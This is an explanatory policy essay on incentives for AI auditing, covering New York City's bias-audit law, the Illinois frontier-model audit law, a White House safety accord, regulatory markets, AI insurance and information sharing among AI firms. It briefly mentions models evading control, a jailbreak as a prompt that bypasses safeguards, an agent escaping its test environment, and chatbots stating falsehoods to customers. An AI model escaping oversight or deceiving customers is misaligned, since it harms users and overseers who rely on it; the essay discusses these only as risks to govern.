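The legal risk of publishing a bad audit matters more when enforcement is weak. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 in the first federal settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in a case about age. Suppose an employer with a bad audit thinks publishing it would add 2 percentage points to its chance of a settlement that size. Publishing would then have an expected cost of $7,300. If the chance of a full year's fine is 1%, hiding the audit has an expected cost of $5,475, so the employer does better by hiding it. If the chance is above about 1.3%, publishing is cheaper. An employer could also avoid the risk of publishing a bad result, and save the auditor's fee, by never commissioning an audit.

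There is good evidence that the chance of a fine was low. According to Wright and colleagues, the law gave DCWP no power to look for violations itself, so enforcement relied on complaints. Job applicants were poorly placed to complain because they often couldn't know that a tool had screened them. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of the law's first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks. According to Langley, DCWP had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found at least 17. A newsletter from the Comptroller, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says DCWP had particular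 trouble when employers disclosed nothing.

The Comptroller's findings make it harder to attribute low compliance to narrow scope alone. They also suggest null compliance is partly a problem of reviewers' effort and expertise, since a second team found many more problems than the first. But 32 companies are too few to estimate how many of the city's employers were breaking the law. Narrow scope may well account for most of the missing audits, while fear of lawsuits better explains why the published ones look so good. Because enforcement was weak, employers risked little by claiming an exemption they didn't deserve or keeping a bad result private.

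Market pressure did little to make up for this. A silent employer may simply not use a tool the law covers, so job applicants can't sensibly assume the worst about it, as the hospital did about a silent developer. Even the reports that students found didn't explain the numbers well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Employers don't have to publish anything about bias among their human recruiters, so an applicant who avoids the algorithm might be worse off. People who need a job also often have to apply wherever they can.

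### Tougher enforcement

DCWP agreed to adopt most of the recommendations in the Comptroller's review, which covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Sam Levine, formerly a senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the agency in January 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November he had more money and staff and a new research division, and was giving particular attention to algorithmic decisions. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, and a list of this kind would have helped AstraZeneca's auditors.

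Some employers now publish bias audits without conceding that the law requires them to. In its *Independent Bias Audit* (2026), the accounting and consulting firm PwC reports results for its tool but reserves the right to argue that the tool falls outside Local Law 144. The audit used 95,715 records from past applications because PwC had not yet started using the tool. This is encouraging, since an audit before deployment gives an employer the chance to fix a problem before the tool rejects anyone.

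The legal risk of publishing audit results is also changing. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, describes a June 2026 federal memo arguing that enforcement based on unequal outcomes contradicts the main US law on job discrimination. If federal agencies act on that view, a ratio of 0.75 becomes less risky to disclose. But private cases continue, including one against the software company Workday over whether vendors can face discrimination claims under state law. Illinois has taken a more direct approach than New York City. The lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that it has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, which gives employers a reason to care about an audit's result as well as whether one was done.

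Tougher enforcement in New York could help show which explanation matters most. If many employers start publishing ratios below 0.8, fear of lawsuits was probably keeping bad results private. If they mostly respond with better-documented claims that the law doesn't cover them, the city will have to change the law's definition to get more audits.

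## What kind of audit market do new laws and government agreements create?

A law that requires audits gives auditors steady customers, but those customers may not want a good audit. A developer that hires an auditor by choice usually hopes to find faults or to convince somebody that its model is safe, while one that is forced to may only want the cheapest report the authorities will accept.

In the earlier example, a developer bears 20% of an expected harm of $100 million. A $10 million audit would prevent $30 million of that harm but leave the developer $4 million worse off. Suppose a new law fines the developer $1 million for having no audit, and another auditor offers a minimal audit for $1 million that prevents only $1 million of harm.

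| Developer's choice | Payment | Harm avoided by developer | Developer's net result | Society's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | $1m fine | $0 | −$1m | $0 |
| Minimal audit | $1m fee | $0.2m | −$0.8m | $0 |
| Thorough audit | $10m fee | $6m | −$4m | +$20m |

The developer buys the minimal audit, and society gains nothing. Tripling the fine for having no audit wouldn't change that. Even if the authorities rejected the minimal audit and fined the developer $3 million, the developer would lose $3.8 million, still slightly less than it would lose with the thorough audit. A mandate therefore has to define an acceptable audit and make a poor audit cost the developer more than it saves.

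### Illinois requires annual audits

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law, SB 315, requires audits of companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. California and New York have similar safety laws with the same revenue threshold, but neither requires an audit. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), New York's RAISE Act originally included a similar audit requirement, but legislators dropped it after months of negotiations under heavy industry influence.

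From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Once a year, an auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with these rules.

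Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must describe the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest within the team. But the text doesn't define a financial interest, so it's unclear whether an auditor could also earn consulting fees from the developer, as Arthur Andersen did from Enron. The developer still chooses its auditor and can replace it every year. The text doesn't require developers to rotate auditors or let the state disqualify bad ones, though even those rules weren't enough in Gujarat.

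The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These limits make sense for security, but they could make it harder for an auditor to defend a disputed finding.

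Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer decides what to remove to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must justify the redactions as far as it safely can. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The officials who enforce the law may therefore know little more about an audit than the public does.

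It should at least be easier to tell who has to comply than it was under New York City's bias-audit law, because coverage depends on computing power and revenue. The state will also publish a list of registered large developers.

The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the $500 million threshold. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, $3 million is 0.006%. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the law gives victims no new right to sue.

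Developers face other pressures besides fines. A published report of serious violations could put off customers, and the law protects employees who report violations to the state. This protection may also encourage auditors to be careful, because an employee who knows about a fault can reveal that the auditor missed it.

A larger weakness is that the auditor mostly checks whether a developer has kept its own promises. The NYU center calls the requirement relatively modest because it doesn't cover a model's capabilities or whether the safeguards are adequate. A developer with weak safeguards could get a clean report by describing them accurately. The law also allows fines when a developer violates its framework, which gives developers a reason to promise little. Several existing frameworks contain phrases such as "we may also solicit external expert input", and no auditor could show that a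 company had broken that promise. The law limits this tactic by requiring every framework to address ten subjects, including cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors, but it leaves most of the standards to the developer.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, while several technology trade groups opposed it. The endorsements are consistent with the earlier models in which companies favour common rules because such rules relieve competitive pressure. A rule requiring audits of a company's own promises is also fairly easy for the company to support.

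### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) notes that the agreement leaves room for later federal legislation. In practice, "morally binding" means that a company that breaks its word faces embarrassment but no fine.

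The Accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed to some in early December:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
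| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is complying |

The companies will thus hire their auditors a month before they must have standards for the auditors to check, and there is no deadline for finishing the audits. With less than a month to choose, a company will probably turn to a firm it already knows. That may be the quickest way to get a competent auditor, but the auditor would then have an existing relationship to protect.

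Avani Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited assurance for AI and would probably gain business from stricter rules on who can do this work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't specify who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. For example, a firm could help design a developer's safety controls and then judge whether they work. It could also agree to an audit that leaves out the main risks, and customers might take its favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system.

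Desai's commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about the proposed remedies, which include minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation. But the gap exists, and the earlier examples of credit ratings and factory audits show how clients can exploit a similar one. Desai also warns against making assurance too expensive for smaller developers.

According to Desai, auditors under the Accord are supposed to assess whether a company's safeguards work, while Illinois only requires them to check whether the company did what it said it would. But the Accord is voluntary, and its enforcement is weaker. Illinois will let a developer meet its requirements by complying with an equivalent federal rule only if that rule requires comparable independent audits, and a voluntary agreement is unlikely to qualify.

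The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The board could fill some of the gaps, for instance by publishing conflict-of-interest rules, if it has the authority and enough expert staff.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if a model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could also use it to avoid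 outside evaluation by offering low fees or unattractive terms and then reporting that nobody was available.

### Regulatory markets

Illinois lets developers choose their auditors but doesn't license them. In a *regulatory market*, government sets required outcomes, and licensed private bodies compete to make sure that companies achieve them. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, develop a proposal that they first published in 2019. It would work as follows:

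1. The government decides what outcome it wants. This could be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a general principle.
2. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, develop ways of achieving that outcome and apply for licences.
3. The government licenses those that can show that their methods work.
4. Every AI company in the field has to hire a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and switch later.
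5. The regulator sets technical requirements for the company, monitors it and can penalise it.
6. The government checks the results, and suspends or revokes the licences of regulators that fall short.

The private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, because the licence is supposed to guarantee quality. Hadfield and Clark hope that this would attract investment in better technology for overseeing AI, which they doubt governments can build themselves. They also want elected governments to decide how much risk is acceptable, instead of leaving such choices to companies and industry standards bodies. (Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which these regulators would oversee.)

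Hadfield and Clark apply the idea to the risk that someone could use a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which developers must hire a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts would judge whether the methods of each company applying for a license justify high confidence that attackers couldn't get meaningful help from a model. As knowledge improved, the group could replace this general principle with more specific requirements.

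A government can compare the records of two private regulators by counting car crashes, but it can't count the biological attacks that good red-teaming prevented. The experts would therefore have to judge a regulator mainly by its methods. This would make competition less useful, because a regulator with a cheaper method couldn't easily prove that the method worked just as well.

Frontier AI may also have too few developers for private regulators to compete over. Hadfield and Clark concede that a competitive market is hard to sustain if only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI. If a regulator needed three clients to cover its costs, the six companies that signed the Accord could support only two regulators, and each would be under strong pressure to keep its clients. Hadfield and Clark suggest that regulators could operate worldwide, with licences from many governments. That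 would help more in areas such as facial recognition, which has many suppliers, than at the frontier, where a regulator entering a new country would often find the same few developers.

Another danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. A private regulator that wants a developer's business might help that developer get around the government's goals. Hadfield and Clark reply that a government could more easily watch five or ten regulators than 1,000 AI companies, and that regulators would have a reason to expose rivals that cheat. They also give two examples of what can go wrong without close oversight. Before the 2008 crisis, credit-rating agencies had legal protection from liability for their errors and no formal government oversight. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft, and supervision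 of that process was badly underfunded.

### A safety seal with legal protection

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a similar licensed private body. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, an unsigned advocacy handout, describes a voluntary version in which a state sets safety goals and authorises several IVOs. Each IVO turns the goals into technical criteria and checks the models of companies that volunteer. Models that pass receive a seal of approval, which they lose if they stop meeting the criteria. An IVO loses its licence if it is no longer independent of the industry.

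Other versions would be compulsory. According to DLA Piper, a bipartisan draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would require large frontier developers to hire federally licensed IVOs. Virginia has ordered a study of whether the idea is feasible.

Customers may not pay much for a voluntary seal that protects strangers. The handout therefore suggests that a state could protect verified companies from some lawsuits, which could be a powerful incentive. Suppose that verification halves the developer's share of the harm in the earlier example, from 20% to 10%. Without verification, the developer expects to lose $20 million. With it, the developer would spend $10 million on the thorough check and bear $7 million of the remaining harm. Verification would therefore save the developer $3 million, even without a mandate.

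But the minimal $1 million check would cost the developer only $10.9 million, including its share of the harm. The lenient verifier is now $6.1 million cheaper than the thorough one, compared with $3.2 million without legal protection. If the developer chooses the lenient verifier, the harm to other people rises from $80 million to $89.1 million. A liability shield therefore makes strict licensing more important, because it increases the amount a developer saves by choosing a lenient verifier.

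Brundage and colleagues propose a narrower kind of protection, "safe harbors" that would cover good-faith auditors and safety researchers only if they followed established best practices. An auditor could then probe a system for weaknesses with less fear of being sued. Unconditional protection would repeat the mistake that Hadfield and Clark identify with rating agencies.

### Paying regulators to stay vigilant

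Governments could also pay private regulators to do a good job. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to compare two kinds of payment. A *bounty* rewards a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. Under a *vigilant* payment, the regulator normally gets the money but loses it if the government finds that it missed an unsafe company.

In the model, a regulator first decides whether to invest in good detection methods. AI companies see its decision and then choose whether to take safety precautions, which slow them down in a race for a valuable market. Over time, companies and regulators tend to copy the strategies that were most profitable for others like them. This approach, called evolutionary game theory, doesn't require anyone to work out the best strategy in advance.

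The table uses the model's main numbers, treating each unit as $1 million. A thorough regulator spends $1 million more per company than a lax one and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while the lax regulator never does. The bounty and the vigilant payment are both $1.2 million.

| How companies behave | Bounty: thorough regulator | Bounty: lax regulator | Vigilant: thorough regulator | Vigilant: lax regulator |
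|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −$1m | $0 | +$0.2m | +$1.2m |
| Always unsafe | −$0.28m | $0 | −$0.57m | $0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is thorough | −$1m | $0 | +$0.2m | $0 |

With bounties, the lax regulator does better in every row. A bounty above about $1.67 million would make thoroughness profitable while companies were unsafe. But once companies noticed the better detection and became safe, the regulator would have nobody to catch. It would then stop investing, and the companies could go back to cutting corners.

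Vigilant payments work in the last row, where companies respond to the quality of oversight. A thorough regulator deters unsafe behaviour and keeps its payment, while a lax one misses it and loses the payment. With these numbers, the payment only has to exceed the $1 million cost of being thorough. But if companies become safe whatever the regulator does, as in the first row, a lax regulator earns more. In the simulations, some regulators grow complacent and unsafe behaviour returns.

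Bova and colleagues note that a flat payment to every regulator would have no effect on quality, because lax regulators would receive it too. The audit fee in Illinois is similar. It can't depend on the findings, so a developer can't pay extra for a clean report, but the auditor also gets no reward for accuracy.

The model also includes the downside of too much caution. If payments are very generous, regulators keep slowing companies down when society would prefer faster progress. A government agency that detected unsafe companies equally well would deter more of them than the private regulators do, but it would also overregulate more. Bova and colleagues find that the concern about overregulation largely disappears when AI could do substantial harm to outsiders, such as harm equal to 20% of the benefit of getting the technology early.

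The hardest requirement in practice is that the government must discover what a private regulator missed. It can find common faults by running its own tests on a sample of models, but a rare and catastrophic fault might go unnoticed until it causes a catastrophe. Bova and colleagues also leave collusion and capture out of their calculations, and warn that private regulators may not want to join a scheme in which one missed fault could ruin them. Their evidence, which they call tentative, supports paying for deterrence rather than for catching offenders, but it doesn't show that a government could run such a scheme for frontier AI.

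### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a body that could supply some of this vigilance. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The AI version would be a non-profit so it could move faster than a government agency, but government would have the final say over its standards. It could punish auditors who do poor work, for instance by revoking their accreditation.

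Standard terms for audits would also make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor. In the opening example, the developer bought the minimal audit because the authorities accepted it. If the oversight body refused to accredit anyone who sold such audits, the developer would have to choose between a thorough audit and a fine. To make the developer choose the audit, the fine would need to be more than $4 million, which is above the Illinois maximum for a single violation.

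Strict accreditation could worsen the shortage of auditors. Trade groups opposed the Illinois law partly because frontier AI has no certified auditors or settled audit methods. The NYU center replies that the law will encourage people to develop them. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* puts the time available at roughly a year and a half, and the companies that signed the Accord have much less time. A mandate can attract new firms faster than it can produce people who understand frontier models.

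Accounting and cybersecurity firms will probably fill part of the gap. Illinois allows an auditor to meet its expertise requirement by having experience contracting with specialists, so a large firm could manage the audit and hire a few outsiders for the technical parts. Desai describes an early product of this kind, which combines a standard examination of a company's data controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Brundage and colleagues suggest tiered accreditation with separate endorsements for specialties, so that a firm could qualify to check cybersecurity without expertise in biological weapons.

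The oversight body would need some of the same scarce experts, and developers might try to capture it as well. But the small number of frontier developers, which makes competition between auditors difficult, would make inspection easier. If six developers each had one audit a year, the body could repeat important parts of two audits. That would be a third of the total, a larger share than was re-checked in Gujarat. Illinois already plans to charge large developers for the cost of administering its law, and a similar fee could pay for these inspections without letting any developer choose its inspector.

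## Can insurance reward companies for safer AI?

An insurer that covers the losses from a client's AI system has a financial reason to measure the risk, refuse clients that lack basic safeguards and charge safer clients less. Fire insurers have long done this with buildings, and a warehouse with sprinklers usually costs less to insure than one without.

Insurance creates moral hazard, because a company that is covered for its losses has less reason to prevent them. A discount for good safeguards has to offset this effect. Insurers also set a deductible, the part of each loss that the client pays itself. An insurer's main advantage over a single company is that it sees accidents across all its clients, so it can learn sooner which precautions work.

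### When a discount pays for certification

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that handles refunds for online shops. Each year there is a 4% chance of an error that costs $5 million, so the expected loss is $200,000. The insurer charges 1.5 times that, or $300,000, to cover staff, reserves and profit. Certification would cut the chance of the error to 2.5% and the expected loss to $125,000. The premium would then fall to $187,500, saving the company $112,500 a year. If certification costs $80,000 a year, including the fixes it leads to, the company's net saving is $32,500 a year.

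In general, certification pays when

*k × m × (E₀ − E₁) + R > C*

where *E₀* and *E₁* are the expected losses before and after certification, *m* is the insurer's markup (1.5 here), *k* is the share of the improvement that the insurer believes in, *R* is any extra profit from customers who prefer a certified product, and *C* is the cost.

| Case | Premium without certificate | Premium with certificate | Cost of certification | Company's net result |
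|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer gives full credit | $300,000 | $187,500 | $80,000 | +$32,500 |
| Insurer gives half credit | $300,000 | $243,750 | $80,000 | −$23,750 |
| Company is a tenth of the size | $30,000 | $18,750 | $80,000 | −$68,750 |

The second row shows why an insurer has to trust the certificate. An insurer that doubts it gives a smaller discount, so the client has no reason to pay for the work. In the third row, the company is smaller and so are its losses, but testing costs the same. A small firm would need almost $70,000 of extra profit from new customers to justify certification, so it will probably care more about winning contracts than about its premium.

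The discount would be no larger if the same fixes also prevented harm to people who could never make a claim.

### AIUC and its standard

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the insurer that helps fund AVERI, sells all the parts of this arrangement together. Rune Kvist, an early product hire at Anthropic, founded it with Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reported that AIUC launched with $15 million from investors, including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. A blog post, *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026), puts its funding at $40 million but doesn't name the investors.

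The standard, AIUC-1, applies to AI agents, systems that take actions as well as answering questions. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) describes 51 requirements, including protecting passwords, keeping an agent's code away from other systems, and human oversight. For each one, a company needs a written policy, a technical safeguard and a working procedure. Outsiders attack the system every quarter to test its protections. Schellman, the first authorised auditor, collects the audit evidence, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate (Schellman, 2026).

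Customers who use a certified agent are then insured, through the Lloyd's of London market, against the failures the standard is meant to prevent. One certified company is Lovable, which lets people build software by describing what they want. Stan reports that 80% of its users are non-technical, so most of them would struggle to check the agent's code themselves. The voice AI company ElevenLabs is also certified, and its example of a failure is an agent that tells a customer something false.

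In October 2026, AIUC announced the product that Desai described, a joint offering with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. It adds AIUC-1 certification to SOC 2, an examination of data controls that many software companies already buy because business customers ask for it. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports the partners' claim that this is the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the offering is still in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027. The partnership could matter more for sales than for testing methods, since it gives AIUC access to a profession that companies already pay for assurance.

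AIUC says that its prices reflect how safe a system is. Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview with two of AIUC's founders, describes the business as building "AI confidence infrastructure", and ElevenLabs says that certification gives companies the confidence to use agents for critical work. These claims come from a seller and its client. It would be better evidence if certified agents caused fewer or smaller losses than similar uncertified ones, and if their owners paid noticeably lower premiums. In *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?* (Konrad, 2025), startup founders' reactions ranged from optimism to the complaint that certification was a "new racket" they would have to pay for.

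The certificate's reliability probably depends on who loses money when a certified agent fails. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports that other insurers back AIUC's policies. If those insurers pay most of the claims while AIUC earns fees and commission from each client it accepts, AIUC's position is closer to that of an ordinary auditor paid by the company it audits. The insurers could correct this by tying AIUC's commission to later claims or by repeating some of the tests.

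### Ordinary policies are starting to exclude AI

Many companies use AI agents while relying on older insurance policies that don't mention them. *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers* (Recamara, 2026) cites an industry report that found most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies not built for autonomous systems. Neely's claim that nobody can deploy an agent without insurance is therefore too strong for now.

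An insurance policy may not make clear whether it covers losses caused by AI, which the law firm Ropes & Gray calls "silent AI" risk. A cyber policy usually pays out after a break-in or a leak of personal data, so it may not pay when a chatbot invents a fact. Air Canada's chatbot invented a discount, and a tribunal made the airline honour it. A technology errors policy is a better fit, but most are written on the assumption that a human made the decision. An insurer may therefore owe money for a risk it never priced, and a client may discover only after an accident that it has no cover.

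Silent cover also gives companies no reward for safety. If an insurer has never asked about AI, careful and reckless users pay the same premium. Excluding AI from general policies could therefore help the market for safer AI by sending companies to specialist insurers that do ask.

Exclusions for AI are becoming more common. AIG and WR Berkley have asked US regulators to approve broad ones, some of which would bar claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the American industry, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Ropes & Gray notes that several insurers have no current plans to use their exclusions. But once an exclusion is approved, an insurer can add it at the next renewal, perhaps with little warning. Other insurers cap payouts for AI below the policy's general limit, or cover clients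 only if they disclose how they govern their AI.

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes a few specialty insurers and many startups moving into the gap. (Trout works for the insurance company AIUC.) Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that one startup, Harbor, raised $10 million to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. This goes further than a quarterly test because the insurer can prevent losses as well as price them.

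The cover available is still modest. AIUC says its policies cover losses of up to $50 million. According to Neely, the company's premise is that a $20 coding agent can do $200 million of damage. A full policy would pay for only a quarter of that. Ropes & Gray says specialty insurers, including those at Lloyd's, often still decline risks from large language models because they find them too unpredictable to price. Insurers generally quote for this cover case by case, so outsiders can't see how much a safer agent saves its owner.

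### Did cyber insurers improve security?

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, and its record is disappointing. In 2019, the economist Sasha Romanosky and three colleagues reported that many insurers' filings with US state regulators showed a flat rate or a price based on the client's size and industry. Only the more sophisticated insurers adjusted the price for the client's security practices, which they assessed through questionnaires. Researchers at RUSI, a British defence think tank, concluded in 2021 that cyber insurance had so far not improved security as hoped.

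Ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, led to a wave of expensive insurance claims around 2020 and 2021. Insurers raised prices and began requiring precautions such as multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. This probably pushed some companies to improve their security, since they couldn't renew their cover otherwise, but it is hard to say how many would have improved anyway after seeing what ransomware did to others.

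A requirement also has little effect if nobody checks that it is met. In 2022, the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel the policy of an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, but Travelers said the company used it only to protect its firewall. The two sides agreed to void the policy. This saved Travelers money, but it had found the problem too late to help prevent the attack.

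AIUC's independent tests address this weakness directly, so there is good reason to expect them to work better than cyber insurers' questionnaires did. But the tests cost money, and an insurer that requires them may lose clients to one that doesn't, especially in years with few claims.

### The mills that insured each other

Fire insurance is a more encouraging case. In 1835, Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island textile mill owner, asked his insurer for a lower premium because he had invested in fire protection. The insurer refused because it charged good and bad mills the same rate. Allen and other mill owners then set up their own mutual insurer. It accepted only well-protected mills, inspected them, and returned money to its members when losses were low. Similar mutuals followed and later helped spread automatic sprinklers. Their successor, FM, still employs engineers to inspect its clients'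 buildings.

Some of the mutuals' success came from selection, because careful owners were the most eager to join. But members also had to keep up their precautions to stay insured. It helped that fires were common enough to learn from, that an inspector could see whether a mill had a working pump, and that the owner's own property was at stake.

Kvist prefers an earlier example, the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin helped found in Philadelphia in 1752. Its history also includes a warning. The company eventually stopped insuring houses with trees in front, because the trees got in the way of firefighters. In 1784, some householders who wanted to keep their trees started a rival insurer that would cover their houses.

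Everyday failures of AI agents resemble mill fires in some of these respects. They are frequent, testers can reproduce many of them, and the company or its customers bear much of the cost. Insurance seems likely to work best for these failures.

### Why catastrophes are harder to insure

A company buys insurance to protect what it could lose. The judgment-proof developer in the earlier example had $2 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, so it has no selfish reason to buy more than $2 billion of cover. With that much cover, a safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm but cut the insurer's expected claims only from $20 million to $10 million. A premium discount based on that reduction would give the developer the same weak incentive it had without insurance.

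Insurers also depend on their clients having accidents at different times. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of a $10 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year, costing $100 million. It would get more than 20 claims in a year less than once every 500 years, so it would be fairly safe with $200 million in reserve. Suppose instead that all 1,000 use the same AI model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a flaw in it causes all of them a $10 million loss at once. The average annual cost is still $100 million, but in the bad year the insurer owes $10 billion. It would need 50 times as much in reserve, and would have to charge higher premiums to cover the cost of holding it.

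Insurers also have no record of past losses from which to set a price. AIUC can use red-teaming to learn how often an agent fails under attack, but this doesn't show how often such attacks will occur or how much damage they will do. For a $1 billion disaster, one expert might put the annual chance at 0.01% and another at 1%. The fair premium, before any markup, is $100,000 on the first estimate and $10 million on the second. An insurer facing that range may reasonably refuse to sell coverage. The Illinois definition of a catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion of property damage, 20 times the most that AIUC says it covers.

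Finally, liability insurance pays only when the client is liable. Stan observes that computer-misuse laws were written on the assumption that the intruder is human, and that product-liability law may apply to a developer only if a court accepts that it covers autonomous systems. AIUC's policies avoid some of this uncertainty by promising payment in a contract. That helps customers covered by the contract, but a third party whose systems were attacked by a rogue agent would still need someone to sue.

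### Compulsory cover, mutuals and government help

Compulsory insurance would address the first of these problems. If the developer with $2 billion had to buy $10 billion of cover, halving the risk would save its insurer $50 million in expected claims. A $30 million safety programme would then be worth buying, whereas it wouldn't be with $2 billion of cover. The government would have to supervise insurers too, because an insurer with too little money could undercut the others, collect premiums for years and go bankrupt when the disaster came.

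Insurers would also have to be willing to sell that much cover. American nuclear operators, whose industry has decades of safety records, buy about $500 million of private liability insurance for each site. If no insurer would sell an AI developer $10 billion of cover, a strict mandate would amount to a ban. Some people would welcome a ban, but a legislature should probably decide that openly instead of leaving it to underwriters.

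A mutual insurer could give developers a reason to watch each other. If six developers shared losses equally, each would pay a sixth of the cost of another's accident. The nuclear operators' mutual shows that such an arrangement can support serious inspections. But most of those operators were regional monopolies that didn't compete for customers, while AI developers would be opening their systems to their closest rivals. A mutual with six members would also provide little protection against a flaw that their systems share, and a $10 billion loss would cost each member almost $1.7 billion.

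Governments can cover losses that are too large for private insurers. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, if a nuclear accident costs more than the private cover, every US reactor operator has to contribute, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. Operators thus have a financial stake in one another's safety. When insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks of September 2001, Congress required them to offer it again and promised to share very large losses, without charging a premium in advance. An AI scheme modelled on the terrorism programme would make cover available, but it would give developers little extra reason to be careful.

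A government could instead charge developers for the risks that only a government can bear. In 2024, Trout proposed a compulsory scheme that would set each developer's fee by surveying experts, including the developers, and spend the money on safety work that benefits all developers. The experts would have no more data on catastrophes than private insurers have, and their estimates could be badly wrong. But the fees can reward safety even if their average is wrong, as long as the experts can tell which developers are safer. If the average fee were $100 million, charging the safest developer $50 million and the riskiest $150 million would give both a reason to improve.

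## Why would rival AI companies share security information?

Insurers learn from accidents at all their clients, and AI companies could learn from attacks on their rivals if they warned each other. A criminal who gets past one chatbot's safeguards can try the same trick on its competitors within the hour, so an early warning is valuable to those competitors. But the company that sends the warning has already been attacked, and it gets nothing in return unless its rivals also share warnings.

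What a company risks depends on what it shares:

| Information | Example | Main costs to the company that shares it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack reports | How a gang tried to steal a model's weights | Staff time, and embarrassment if the attack worked |
| Weaknesses | A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards | More attacks if the details leak before there is a fix |
| Misuse patterns | Signs that a customer is using a model to write malware | Privacy complaints, and clues about how the company monitors its users |
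| Incident lessons | How an AI agent got out of its test environment | Lawsuits, attention from regulators, and clues about unreleased models |

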